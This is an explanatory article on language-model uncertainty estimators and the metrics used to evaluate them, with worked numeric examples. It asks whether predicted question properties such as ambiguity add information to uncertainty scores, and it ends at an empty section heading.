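# Adding predicted question properties to language-model uncertainty estimates: methods, evidence and limits

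## How is a language model's uncertainty measured, and what would count as an improvement?

An uncertainty estimator gives each of a language model's answers a number for how unsure the model is of it. Large language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so a reader cannot tell them apart by tone. A good estimator would let a system withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person. Most estimators use the model's own output, either the probabilities it gave to the words of one answer or the spread of several answers to the same question. Some researchers now add a prediction about the question, such as a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the question is ambiguous or that its answer will change within a few years. Whether this addition helps depends on the measure used. Papers on the subject use at least five measures, and one can improve while another gets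 worse.

### From one answer to a number

Suppose a language model is asked "Which city hosted the 1952 Summer Olympics?" and correctly answers "Helsinki, Finland". Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This answer has three tokens. For the first, the model gives "Helsinki" a probability of 0.5 and "Oslo" and "London" 0.25 each. For the second, it gives the comma 0.8 and a full stop 0.2. For the third, it gives "Finland" 1. These numbers are invented and simpler than real ones.

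Token-level estimators compress these probabilities into one score. The most common is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ) )

Here T is the number of tokens and p(xₜ) is the probability of token t given the question and the tokens before it. The three probabilities multiply to 0.4, so the perplexity is 0.4 to the power −1/3, or about 1.36. A model certain of every token would score 1. The answer "Helsinki" alone would have a perplexity of 2, even though the doubt about the city is the same, because the longer answer's perplexity also averages in the easy tokens that follow.

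Entropy takes in the alternatives as well as the chosen token. At position t it is

Hₜ = −Σ pₜ(w) log pₜ(w)

with the sum running over every token w in the vocabulary. In the example it comes to 1.04 at the city, 0.50 at the comma and 0 at "Finland". Mean token entropy is the average, 0.51. Maximum token entropy is the largest value, 1.04, which padding cannot dilute, though a hesitation over some trivial word can set it.

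Sampling-based estimators need several answers. Suppose the same model, run four times with some randomness, gives "Helsinki", "Helsinki, Finland", "Helsinki" and "Oslo". Lexical similarity is the average word overlap over all pairs of the K answers:

lexical similarity = 2/(K(K−1)) · Σ sim(yᵢ, yⱼ), over pairs i < j

If sim is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two answers, the six pairs score 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.33. Low similarity means high uncertainty, so users of this estimator reverse its sign. Here the average overstates the uncertainty, because "Helsinki" and "Helsinki, Finland" score only 0.5 despite being the same answer.

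Semantic entropy removes that fault. A second, smaller model trained to judge whether one text follows from another sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, and the estimator is the entropy over groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ (|Cₘ|/K) log Pₘ

Here |Cₘ| is the number of answers in group m, and Pₘ is the group's probability, either summed from the model's token probabilities or taken as the group's share of the samples. With shares, three answers for Helsinki and one for Oslo give 0.56.

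The graph-Laplacian measure, which most tables list as EigValLaplacian or EigV, does without hard groups. It starts from a K-by-K matrix S of similarities between answers. With D as the diagonal matrix of the row sums of S, one forms L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2), finds its eigenvalues λₖ, and computes

EigValLaplacian = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

If two answers have similarity 1 when they share a meaning and 0 when they don't, the sum equals the number of groups, which is 2 in the example. Partial similarities give values in between, so one can treat the sum as a continuous count of different answers.

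SAR, short for "shifting attention to relevance", weights each token by how much it matters. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, give the steps. Delete one token, measure how far the meaning of question plus answer shifts, repeat for every token, and scale these shifts so that they add up to 1. The token score is the weighted sum of −log p(xₜ). If the weights for "Helsinki", the comma and "Finland" were 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25, the score would be 0.50, compared with 0.31 for a plain average. The full estimator then goes through the K sampled answers, turns each token score into a probability P′ = exp(−score), and adds credit for agreement with the other samples:

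SAR = −(1/K) · Σₖ log( P′ₖ + (1/τ) · Σ g(yₖ, yⱼ) P′ⱼ ), the inner sum running over j ≠ k

where g is a similarity between answers and τ a constant. SAR thus mixes token probabilities with sampling. The name does not always cover both steps: Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, describe SAR as relevance-weighted entropy summed over the tokens, and mention no comparison between samples.

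Benchmark tables also include two other kinds of estimator. One asks the model to state its confidence in words or figures (verbalised confidence). The other asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "True". In practice, all these estimators differ in the access and computation they need. Perplexity and token entropy take almost no extra computation but need token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Lexical similarity and EigValLaplacian need only text, but the model has to generate several more answers.

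### Error prediction as a task

Researchers test an estimator by collecting a model's answers to a set of questions, marking each answer right or wrong, and checking how well the estimator's score predicts the mark. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos call this error prediction in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). Pletenev and colleagues call it self-knowledge estimation and label correct answers 1. The score can come directly from the estimator or from an error predictor, a small model trained on marked answers that turns one or more uncertainty scores into a probability of error.

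Any evaluation of uncertainty estimates depends on how the model's answers are graded. The simplest method is string containment, which marks an answer right if it contains the reference answer. If the reference is "Helsinki", then "Helsinki, Finland" passes, but so does "Not Helsinki but Oslo". Pletenev and colleagues use a measure called In-Accuracy, which, judging by its name, is a test of this kind. Measures of word overlap such as ROUGE-L have a similar weakness. Vashurin and colleagues point out that a single negation can reverse an answer's meaning while barely changing the overlap. These measures also need a cut-off between right and wrong, which has been chosen fairly arbitrarily.

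Recent work therefore tends to use another language model as judge. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to mark the answers in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, citing incomplete reference answers, arbitrary cut-offs, and the risk that the uncertainty score and the grading measure are linked for reasons unrelated to correctness. Results can still depend on the choice of grader. Staliūnaitė and colleagues graded the same answers with a small judge model, Gemma-2-2B, and with AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency. On AmbigQA, which contains many ambiguous questions, Qwen3-14B got 52.6% right according to the judge and 33.2% according to AlignScore, so the two graders must have labelled at least 19% of the answers differently. They disagreed, for example, on whether "2001" matched the reference answer "2001 fiscal year". On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, their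 results were only about one percentage point apart. Changing the grader does not solve the problem of outdated reference answers.

### Ranking and calibration

An uncertainty score discriminates well if wrong answers tend to get higher uncertainty than right ones, whatever the numerical values. It is well calibrated if its values match actual error rates, so that answers given a 30% chance of error are wrong 30% of the time. The ten invented answers below show that a score can have one of these properties without the other. The "raw" column gives an error predictor's probability of error for each answer. The next column is the raw value times five, and the last is the overall error rate, 0.40, repeated for every answer.

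| Answer | Outcome | Raw | Raw × 5 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 2 | right | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | right | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | right | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 6 | right | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 8 | right | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

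AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. For example, four wrong and six right answers make 24 pairs. If the wrong answer has the higher score in 19 of them, AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Assigning scores at random would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

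AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve comes from flagging answers as errors one at a time, starting with the most uncertain. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers flagged so far. The area is the average precision each time a wrong answer is flagged, which here is the average of 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2, or 0.81. The chance level is 0.40, the share of wrong answers. If right answers are the positive class instead, the same ranking gives 0.86 against a chance level of 0.60, so readers need to know which class is positive and how common it is to interpret an AUPRC.

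PRR, the prediction rejection ratio, measures what a system gains by refusing its most uncertain answers. Drop them one at a time, record the accuracy of those that remain, and take the area A under that curve. Then

PRR = (A − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

where A_random comes from dropping answers at random and A_perfect from dropping all the wrong ones first. For the ten answers the three areas are 0.778, 0.600 and 0.887, and PRR is 0.62. A useless ranking scores about 0 and a perfect one 1.

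ECE, the expected calibration error, compares stated with observed frequencies. Sort the answers into B bins by stated probability and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |stated_b − observed_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N the total, and the other two terms are the average stated probability and the actual error rate in the bin. With two bins of five, the raw scores average 0.04 and 0.12 against true error rates of 0.20 and 0.60, which gives an ECE of 0.32. After multiplication by five the averages match exactly. The Brier score uses no bins: it is the average of (pᵢ − eᵢ)², with pᵢ the stated probability of error and eᵢ equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

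| Metric | Raw | Raw × 5 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| AUPRC, wrong answers as positive | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| PRR | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

Multiplying by five corrected the calibration and left the three ranking metrics unchanged, as any strictly increasing rescaling would, because those metrics depend only on the order of the answers. In practice, one has to fit the rescaling on answers not used for the test. Vashurin and colleagues did this with isotonic regression, fitting a curve in which the expected quality of an answer falls as uncertainty rises. The gap between confidence and quality shrank, and PRR stayed about the same.

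The constant column is perfectly calibrated as measured by ECE, but it is useless for choosing between answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each, where always stating 0.5 gave an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. In the same simulation, a confidence that depended only on the question's difficulty, and not on the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.83. A question property that tracks difficulty can therefore raise AUROC over a mixed pool of questions without helping to choose between two answers to the same question.

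Choosing among real estimators by calibration alone can also lead to one that ranks answers badly. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, computed seven metrics for 16 estimators on TriviaQA answers from Qwen3-1.7B. Eccentricity, which measures how far sampled answers lie from their common centre, had the best ECE (0.41) and Brier score (0.33) but the worst AUROC (0.37), which is below chance. Perplexity ranked answers far better, with an AUROC of 0.71, but its ECE was 0.74.

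### The trouble with PRR and the word "calibration"

Pletenev and colleagues write that a higher PRR indicates "better calibration between uncertainty and actual answer correctness", and they report gains in PRR as gains in calibration. This is a mistake, because the raw and rescaled columns in the ten-answer example have the same PRR but very different calibration. Looser uses of the term are common. Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe as "well-calibrated" a measure that keeps errors low among the answers a system accepts first, which also depends on order. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a comparison of 16 estimators on five models, uses similar wording for a test scored by PRR. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, instead treat calibration and the decision to abstain as separate tasks and test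 calibration only for scores between 0 and 1, which seems right. What "improved calibration" means in this literature therefore depends on the metric used.

Papers that report a PRR do not all compute it the same way. *Why Don't You Know?* stops the rejection curve once 75% of the answers are rejected, whereas the usual curve continues until all are. Pletenev and colleagues report a PRR of 0.77 and an AUROC of 0.48 for EigValLaplacian on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. That AUROC is about chance level, which should give a PRR near 0 under the definition above. Their PRR values are also highest on MuSiQue, where the model gets roughly one question in nine right, and lowest on TriviaQA and Natural Questions (a set of real search queries), where it does much better. These results suggest that their PRR is a rejection measure on a different scale, which varies with the dataset's error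 rate. If so, their values may still be comparable within a dataset, but not with another paper's PRR.

An error predictor trained on answers marked right or wrong also learns the right scale for its scores, so it will usually have a better ECE than a raw estimator even if its extra inputs are worthless. To show that a predicted property helps, a study needs a baseline predictor trained in the same way on the uncertainty score alone and tested on the same answers with the same labels. If adding the property raises AUROC or PRR above that baseline, the property has improved the ranking of the answers. A lower ECE with no change in AUROC is much weaker evidence, because rescaling the scores might have achieved it.

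### How well plain estimators do

The baseline is higher than one might expect, at least on easy questions. Cao and colleagues tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families. The table gives the range of AUROC across these models.

| Estimator | Extra samples | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.876–0.895 | 0.706–0.749 |
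| Semantic entropy | 8 | 0.817–0.851 | 0.708–0.812 |
| SAR | 8 | 0.879–0.894 | 0.688–0.789 |
| EigValLaplacian | 8 | 0.852–0.889 | 0.738–0.825 |

The dataset matters more here than the estimator. On TriviaQA, sampling eight extra answers gives almost no improvement over perplexity. On Natural Questions, EigValLaplacian beats perplexity by about 0.08 on each of the five Qwen models and matches it on the two Gemma models. Cao and colleagues' method, which turns the groups of sampled answers into a multiple-choice question for the model, scored 0.92 to 0.94 on TriviaQA and 0.82 to 0.85 on Natural Questions. A question property that raised perplexity's score from 0.73 to 0.76 would be a real improvement but would still leave it well below that method.

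PRR scores are also close together in *Why Don't You Know?*. On questions with a single correct answer, averaged over five models including GPT-4.1, perplexity scores 0.556, EigValLaplacian 0.580, semantic entropy 0.589 and mean token entropy 0.593. All 16 estimators score between 0.45 and 0.64, and all of them do worse on average when the test also includes questions with several valid answers or missing context. Staliūnaitė and colleagues' baselines vary more. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, an error predictor trained on semantic entropy alone had a PRR of 0.641, one trained on SAR 0.735, and one trained on all six of their estimators 0.787. On AmbigQA, the same three scored 0.421, 0.525 and 0.555. Semantic entropy has the most room for improvement of the three, which matters when interpreting results where an added property appears to help it most.

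Uncertainty estimators can perform close to chance when small models attempt hard tasks. When Ou and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer the school mathematics problems of GSM8K without intermediate reasoning, no estimator had an AUROC above 0.55. For 14 of the 16 estimators, AUPRC was between 0.02 and 0.04, which is roughly what chance gives when about 2% of the answers are right and right answers are the positive class. Over all their tests of small open models, EigValLaplacian and a closely related estimator computed from the same similarity matrix had the best average rank.

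Uncertainty estimates do worse on calibration than on ranking. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-32B, Cao and colleagues found that the plain probability of the answer ranked better than semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.844. But its Brier score, where lower is better, was nearly twice as high, at 0.227 against 0.120 for semantic entropy mapped to the range from 0 to 1. Müller and colleagues examined 685,000 long answers from up to 20 models to science and arithmetic questions. They found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, pushes nearly all the probability onto one option and makes token probabilities less reliable as measures of confidence. The confidence that models stated was biased and only weakly related to correctness. The share of samples that agree on an answer gave the most reliable calibration.

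Most of this evidence comes from open models that expose their token probabilities. *Why Don't You Know?* includes a limited test of two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. These models don't expose token probabilities, so the test could only use estimators that work from text. Performance also fell in this test when questions had several valid answers or lacked context.

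## Why could a fact about the question add anything to the uncertainty score?

A question property can improve error prediction only if answers with the same uncertainty score differ in accuracy depending on the property. For example, among answers with a perplexity of 1.4, a model might be right 55% of the time on questions whose answer changes over the years and 85% of the time on questions whose answer stays the same. An error predictor that uses the property can then give each group its own probability of being correct, which will be closer to the group's actual accuracy than one probability shared by both. If the model were right 70% of the time on both groups, the property would not improve predictions at that score.

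Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, S the uncertainty score and Z the property. Z adds something to S when P(Y = 1 | S, Z) differs from P(Y = 1 | S). Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, prove a general version of this for strictly proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, which a forecaster can optimise on average only by stating the true probability. Extra information improves the expected score unless the outcome is independent of it given the old information. Their theorem assumes ideal forecasts that state the exact conditional probabilities. An error predictor trained on a few hundred answers only estimates those probabilities, and a useless extra input can make it worse on new questions.

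A correlation between the property and errors is therefore not enough to show that the property would add information to the uncertainty score. A model may well make more mistakes on questions about changing facts, but if its perplexity rises on them by the right amount, the score already contains that information. A later section reports correlations between uncertainty scores and evergreen labels, but these also don't establish whether the property adds information.

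A predicted question property probably overlaps somewhat with the uncertainty score, because the wording of a question predicts much of the uncertainty. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) sampled ten answers per question from small Qwen2.5 models and labelled each question by whether its semantic entropy was above the median. A simple word-count classifier given only the question predicted this label with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.89 in the 11 combinations of model and factual dataset that passed their checks. A property predicted from the same wording can improve the score only by adding information the score doesn't already contain.

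Knowing which group a question belongs to could add information to the uncertainty score in two cases. The groups may differ in accuracy at the same score, or the score may track errors in one group and hardly at all in the other.

### Different accuracy at the same score

Suppose every answer has a confidence of 0.70. Half the answers come from a group of questions on which the model is right 85% of the time, and half from a group on which it is right 55% of the time. Overall accuracy is 70%, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated. An error predictor that receives the group as an input would instead output 0.85 or 0.55.

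| Metric | Score alone | Score and property |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.2100 | 0.1875 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

A calibrated probability p has an average Brier score of p(1 − p). With the uncertainty score alone, this is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Adding the property lowers it by 0.0225 to 0.1875, the average of 0.85 × 0.15 and 0.55 × 0.45.

AUROC starts at 0.50 because all the scores are tied. The property splits the questions into a weaker group, which contains 75% of the wrong answers, and a stronger group, which contains 61% of the right ones. A random pair of one wrong and one right answer is therefore in the correct order with probability 0.75 × 0.61, or about 0.46. The two answers are in the same group, and still tied, with probability 0.45. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.68. ECE can't show this improvement because it was already zero.

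If a share q of the questions has the property and accuracy differs by d between the groups, the gain in Brier score at that confidence is

gain = q(1 − q) · d²

Because the gap in accuracy is squared, small differences add almost nothing. A gap of 10 percentage points instead of 30 would give a gain of only 0.0025, even with groups of equal size. An imperfect classifier also greatly reduces the gain. If it assigns 80% of each group correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to whether the answer is right, accuracy is 79% in one predicted group and 61% in the other. The gain then falls from 0.0225 to 0.0081, and AUROC falls from 0.68 to 0.61.

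*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the theory behind this example. Grouping loss is the loss that remains when cases with the same score have different true probabilities. For the Brier score, it is the variance of those probabilities. Splitting the cases into groups measures only the variance between groups. The 0.0225 in the example is therefore a lower bound on the grouping loss, because accuracy may also vary between questions within each group.

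An older decomposition of the Brier score shows why ECE is a poor guide here:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration error, resolution measures how much accuracy varies between stated probabilities, and uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. In the example, the property raises resolution from 0 to 0.0225 and does not change the other two terms. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar contrast between two real confidence signals on 842 questions. The confidence that models stated in words had a better ECE than agreement among samples (0.037 against 0.070), mostly because it stayed close to the average accuracy. But it had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147).

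In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by the agreement between its sampled answers. The confidence looked well calibrated overall and for Americans and French people, but it was far off for Indian and Chinese people. To correct this, they sorted the questions into eight groups using the model's internal representation of each question, then calibrated each group separately.

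The benefit of calibrating by group varied widely. For questions about who composed a piece of music, ordinary calibration lowered the Brier score from 0.242 to 0.203, and calibration by group lowered it further to 0.190. For birth dates, calibration by group lowered it only from 0.1025 to 0.1021. Calibration by group helped most when the uncertainty score was poor. When Mistral-7B stated its own confidence on the composer questions, it lowered the Brier score from 0.341 to 0.266. Some of the reported Brier scores exceed 1, so they evidently sum the error over both outcomes, and halving these figures makes them comparable with the worked example. Because each group had its own calibration curve, the gains may also partly reflect the uncertainty score working better in some groups than in others.

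A more recent example has a larger gap, though its groups depend on the model's reasoning, not on the question. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examines Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions with a predicted confidence of 70–80%. Overall accuracy was 74.7%, close to the average confidence of 76.1%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% otherwise. These figures imply that about 39% of the answers were in the less accurate group, and that separating the groups could lower the Brier score in this confidence range by about 0.039.

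Fedorova and colleagues had already calibrated the predictor by topic, which is a question property, but this large difference remained. Adding groups based on the reasoning cut the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% across four benchmarks. Using those groups alone also improved calibration across topics. An uncertainty score therefore misses some information about how the model reached its answer, and a property of the question may not capture that information.

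### A score that works in only one group

Suppose an estimator gives only two scores, low and high uncertainty, and a quarter of the answers fall in each cell of this table. Each figure is the share of answers in that cell that are right.

| Group | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Both | 80% | 60% | 70% |

In group A the score is a fairly good guide, with an AUROC of 0.74, but in group B it is no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. An error predictor that ignores the groups gives each question the pooled figure for its score, either 80% or 60%, which yields a Brier score of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.62. Using the figure for each cell instead would lower the Brier score to 0.19 and raise the AUROC to 0.68.

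Adding a constant for each group cannot produce this gain. In group B, the probability of error should be higher than the pooled figure for answers with low uncertainty and lower for answers with high uncertainty, but a constant moves both in the same direction. Since both groups have an average accuracy of 70%, the best-fitting constant is zero. No other constant raises AUROC above 0.62, and a large one lowers it by ranking every answer in one group ahead of every answer in the other.

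The repair is to let the property change the slope. One can write a logistic error predictor as

log-odds of error = a + b·S + c·Z + d·S·Z

with S equal to 1 for high uncertainty and Z equal to 1 for group B. The term c·Z is the constant for the group, and d·S·Z changes how much the score counts there. The example needs a = −2.20, b = 2.20, c = 1.35 and d = −2.20, so that b and d cancel in group B and the score has no effect. Without the product term, the fitted c is zero. A researcher who simply added the property to a logistic regression would conclude that it was useless. A decision tree or a separate curve for each group could find the pattern, as could the gated models described in the next section. All of these have to estimate the score's slope within each group, which takes more marked answers than estimating a single constant.

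Ambiguous questions are a plausible source of this pattern. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Robert Borden held office until July, when Arthur Meighen replaced him, so either name is correct. When a question has only one answer, disagreement between samples usually indicates missing knowledge, but here it comes from the question. A group of such questions would have high uncertainty without a matching rise in errors, at least if the grader accepts all the correct answers. A later section covers whether ambiguity labels improve error prediction.

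### When the property comes from the score itself

The argument so far assumes that the property adds information from outside the score. If a classifier predicts the property from the uncertainty scores alone, its output is a function of those scores, so once the scores are known, the output cannot change the probability that the answer is right. This follows from the data processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) state in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* as I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), meaning that no computation t on the data X can increase the information that X holds about Y.

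An experiment may still show a gain, for either of two reasons. The first is that the added input lets the model fit a pattern it otherwise couldn't. Suppose an estimator gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 equally often, with error rates of 40%, 10% and 40%. A logistic regression on the score alone can't fall and then rise, so its best fit is flat and its AUROC is 0.50. Adding the distance from 2 as a second input raises AUROC to 0.66. This distance is calculated from the score, so it adds no information, but it lets the regression use information the score already contained. Xu and colleagues make the same point with encrypted messages. Decryption adds no information in the strict sense, but it lets a reader with limited computing power use the text.

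The other source is extra training labels. An error predictor might learn from 200 answers marked right or wrong, while the property classifier learned from many thousands of labelled questions. If the property is related to errors, the larger set can help to find a pattern that 200 answers are too few to establish. The improvement then comes from the additional labels, which would be unnecessary if the predictor had enough marked answers.

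Most predicted properties come from the question's text, so this limit does not rule them out. But a property predicted from the text cannot hold more information about errors than the text does. A useful control is to train the same kind of text classifier to predict directly whether the model will answer correctly. If that works equally well, the question's wording is useful, but there is no special reason to credit ambiguity or changing answers.

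### Easy questions and right answers

An uncertainty score may rank answers well because it is higher for hard questions, or because it is higher for bad answers to the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured these two effects separately. Five open reasoning models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families answered each of 258 questions 512 times. The questions came from two years of the AIME mathematics competition and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For every answer, the researchers averaged four measures of token certainty, including negative entropy and the logit gap (the difference in log-probability between the most probable and the twentieth most probable token).

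Within-question AUROC compares right and wrong answers to the same question. The cross-question C-index compares two questions that the model gets right at different rates. It is the probability that average certainty is higher on the question the model gets right more often. Chance level is 0.5 for both measures.

| Certainty measure | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question C-index |
|---|---|---|
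| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Maximum log-probability | 0.528 | 0.659 |

The cross-question figure was higher in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure, although the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34 of them. Negative entropy and maximum log-probability were barely better than chance at picking out the right answers to a given question. Because AUROC and the C-index are different measures, Zhou and colleagues also directly compared pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The logit gap put 80.1% of pairs from different questions in the correct order, against 58.3% of pairs from the same question.

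Part of the difference comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which count towards the C-index but can't be used for the within-question measure. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both right and wrong answers, the C-index for the logit gap fell to 0.666, against 0.615 within questions, and the interval for the difference just included zero. For the larger Gemma model, the within-question figure was higher, though the intervals were wide. So certainty is a good indicator of very easy and very hard questions, but the evidence for its advantage on questions of medium difficulty is weaker.

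The timing of the signal also supports this. Over the first 1,000 tokens of an answer, the logit gap had a C-index of 0.723 but a within-question AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level. At that stage it could rank questions by difficulty but, much like a question property, could not distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same question. Over the last 1,000 tokens, the within-question AUROC was 0.626.

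These results matter because a question property is the same for every answer to a question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the formula:

pooled AUROC = λ · within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) · between-question AUROC

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question. A score that depends only on the question ties all the answers to it, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. Adding a property to another score moves all the answers to a question together and leaves their order unchanged. Changing the slope doesn't alter the order either, unless it cancels or reverses the score's effect. Apart from that exception, a question property can improve only the ranking across questions.

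This restriction doesn't show up in a standard benchmark with one answer per question, where λ is zero and AUROC measures only ranking across questions. Even with 512 answers per question, 99% of the right–wrong pairs in Zhou and colleagues' data came from different questions, and the logit gap had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but only 0.583 within questions. Bulut found a larger gap in published answers from DeepSeek-R1-family models, where a classifier using a model's internal state after four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 over all problems but 0.496 within problems. On 192,000 answers, a simple estimate of difficulty, the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, reached 0.873 without using the answer being scored.

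A system that decides which questions to answer and which to pass to a person needs to rank questions against each other, so a property of the question could be valuable. Like such a property, sampling-based estimators such as semantic entropy can rank only across questions, because they give a single score to the whole set of answers sampled for a question.

A property also has to improve on token certainty at the task token certainty already does best. Any gain measured on a mix of datasets needs a further check, because it may come only from telling the datasets apart. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) describes a benchmark whose parts range in accuracy from about 40% to over 80%. Most of the answer pairs used to compute its pooled AUROC come from different parts, and the pooled AUROC can rank two methods in the opposite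 order from their ranking within the parts. Similarly, a property that separates quiz questions from search queries could raise a pooled AUROC without improving it within either set.

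## How is the property predicted and joined to the uncertainty score?

Adding a question property to an uncertainty score takes a property classifier, which learns from labelled questions, and an error predictor, which learns from graded answers. Building and testing the two takes six steps:

1. Label a set of questions for the property, for example as ambiguous or not. No model has to answer them.
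2. Train a classifier on these labels, or write a prompt that asks a language model for the label.
3. Run the answering model on a separate set of questions and grade its answers.
4. Compute each answer's uncertainty score and each question's predicted property.
5. Fit the error predictor on part of the graded answers, once with the property and once without.
6. Compare the two versions on the remaining answers.

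The questions in step 3 should be new to the classifier. A classifier is more accurate on its own training questions than on new ones, so an error predictor fitted on the training questions would rely on the property too much. For the same reason, step 5 should use the classifier's probabilities rather than human labels.

The last two steps are easy to get wrong with few answers. Pletenev and colleagues, who had 500 questions per dataset, tuned seven kinds of error predictor on 100 graded answers, then averaged the probabilities from the best two. With 100 answers, half of them wrong, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.05, so small differences between the seven are mostly noise. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried five network sizes and three learning rates. Except on their smallest dataset, they reported the best result on the same validation answers they had used to choose it.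 They acknowledge that this may overstate performance.

### Four sources of the property

| Source | Preparation | Needed for each new question |
|---|---|---|
| Small text encoder | Labelled questions, usually thousands, and a short training run | The question text and one fast pass |
| Prompted language model | A prompt, perhaps with a few examples | A further language-model call |
| Probe on hidden states | Labelled questions and an open model | The answering model's internal values |
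| Outside statistics | A table to look things up in | The question's subject, matched to the right entry |

A text encoder turns a question into a list of numbers (an embedding), from which a final layer predicts the property. Pletenev and colleagues' evergreen classifier, EG-E5, is an encoder trained on 3,487 questions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.91, while 12 prompted language models scored between 0.37 and 0.88. EG-E5 may have scored higher partly because it learned the labelling rules from questions from the same source as the test questions. On FreshQA, a dataset from another source, it scored 0.85.

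Prompting makes a new property easy to try. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, asked a language model yes-or-no questions such as whether a prompt was ambiguous or related to mathematics. They note that this adds computation and delay, and that label quality varies with the model.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the answering model's hidden states, the internal values the model computes at each token. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. On AmbigQA, the probes identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, while no single uncertainty score exceeded 0.55. On TriviaQA, where a language model had supplied the ambiguity labels, the probes reached only 0.54 to 0.56, no better than the uncertainty scores.

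These hidden states came from the last token of the answer, so they may also contain information about whether the answer is right. Probing the last token of the question avoids this problem. The paper is also unclear about the final ambiguity classifier's inputs. One passage lists only uncertainty scores, while another includes hidden states. The classifier's AUROC of 0.72 on AmbigQA suggests that it used the hidden states. If it used only the scores, it could add no outside information, for the reason given in the previous section.

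Outside statistics, such as a Wikipedia page's view count, need no labels or training. But a program has to work out what the question is about, and "Jordan" could mean a country or a basketball player. Some properties need no prediction. For questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) uses table size, column types and query complexity as inputs to recalibration.

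### The property as one more input

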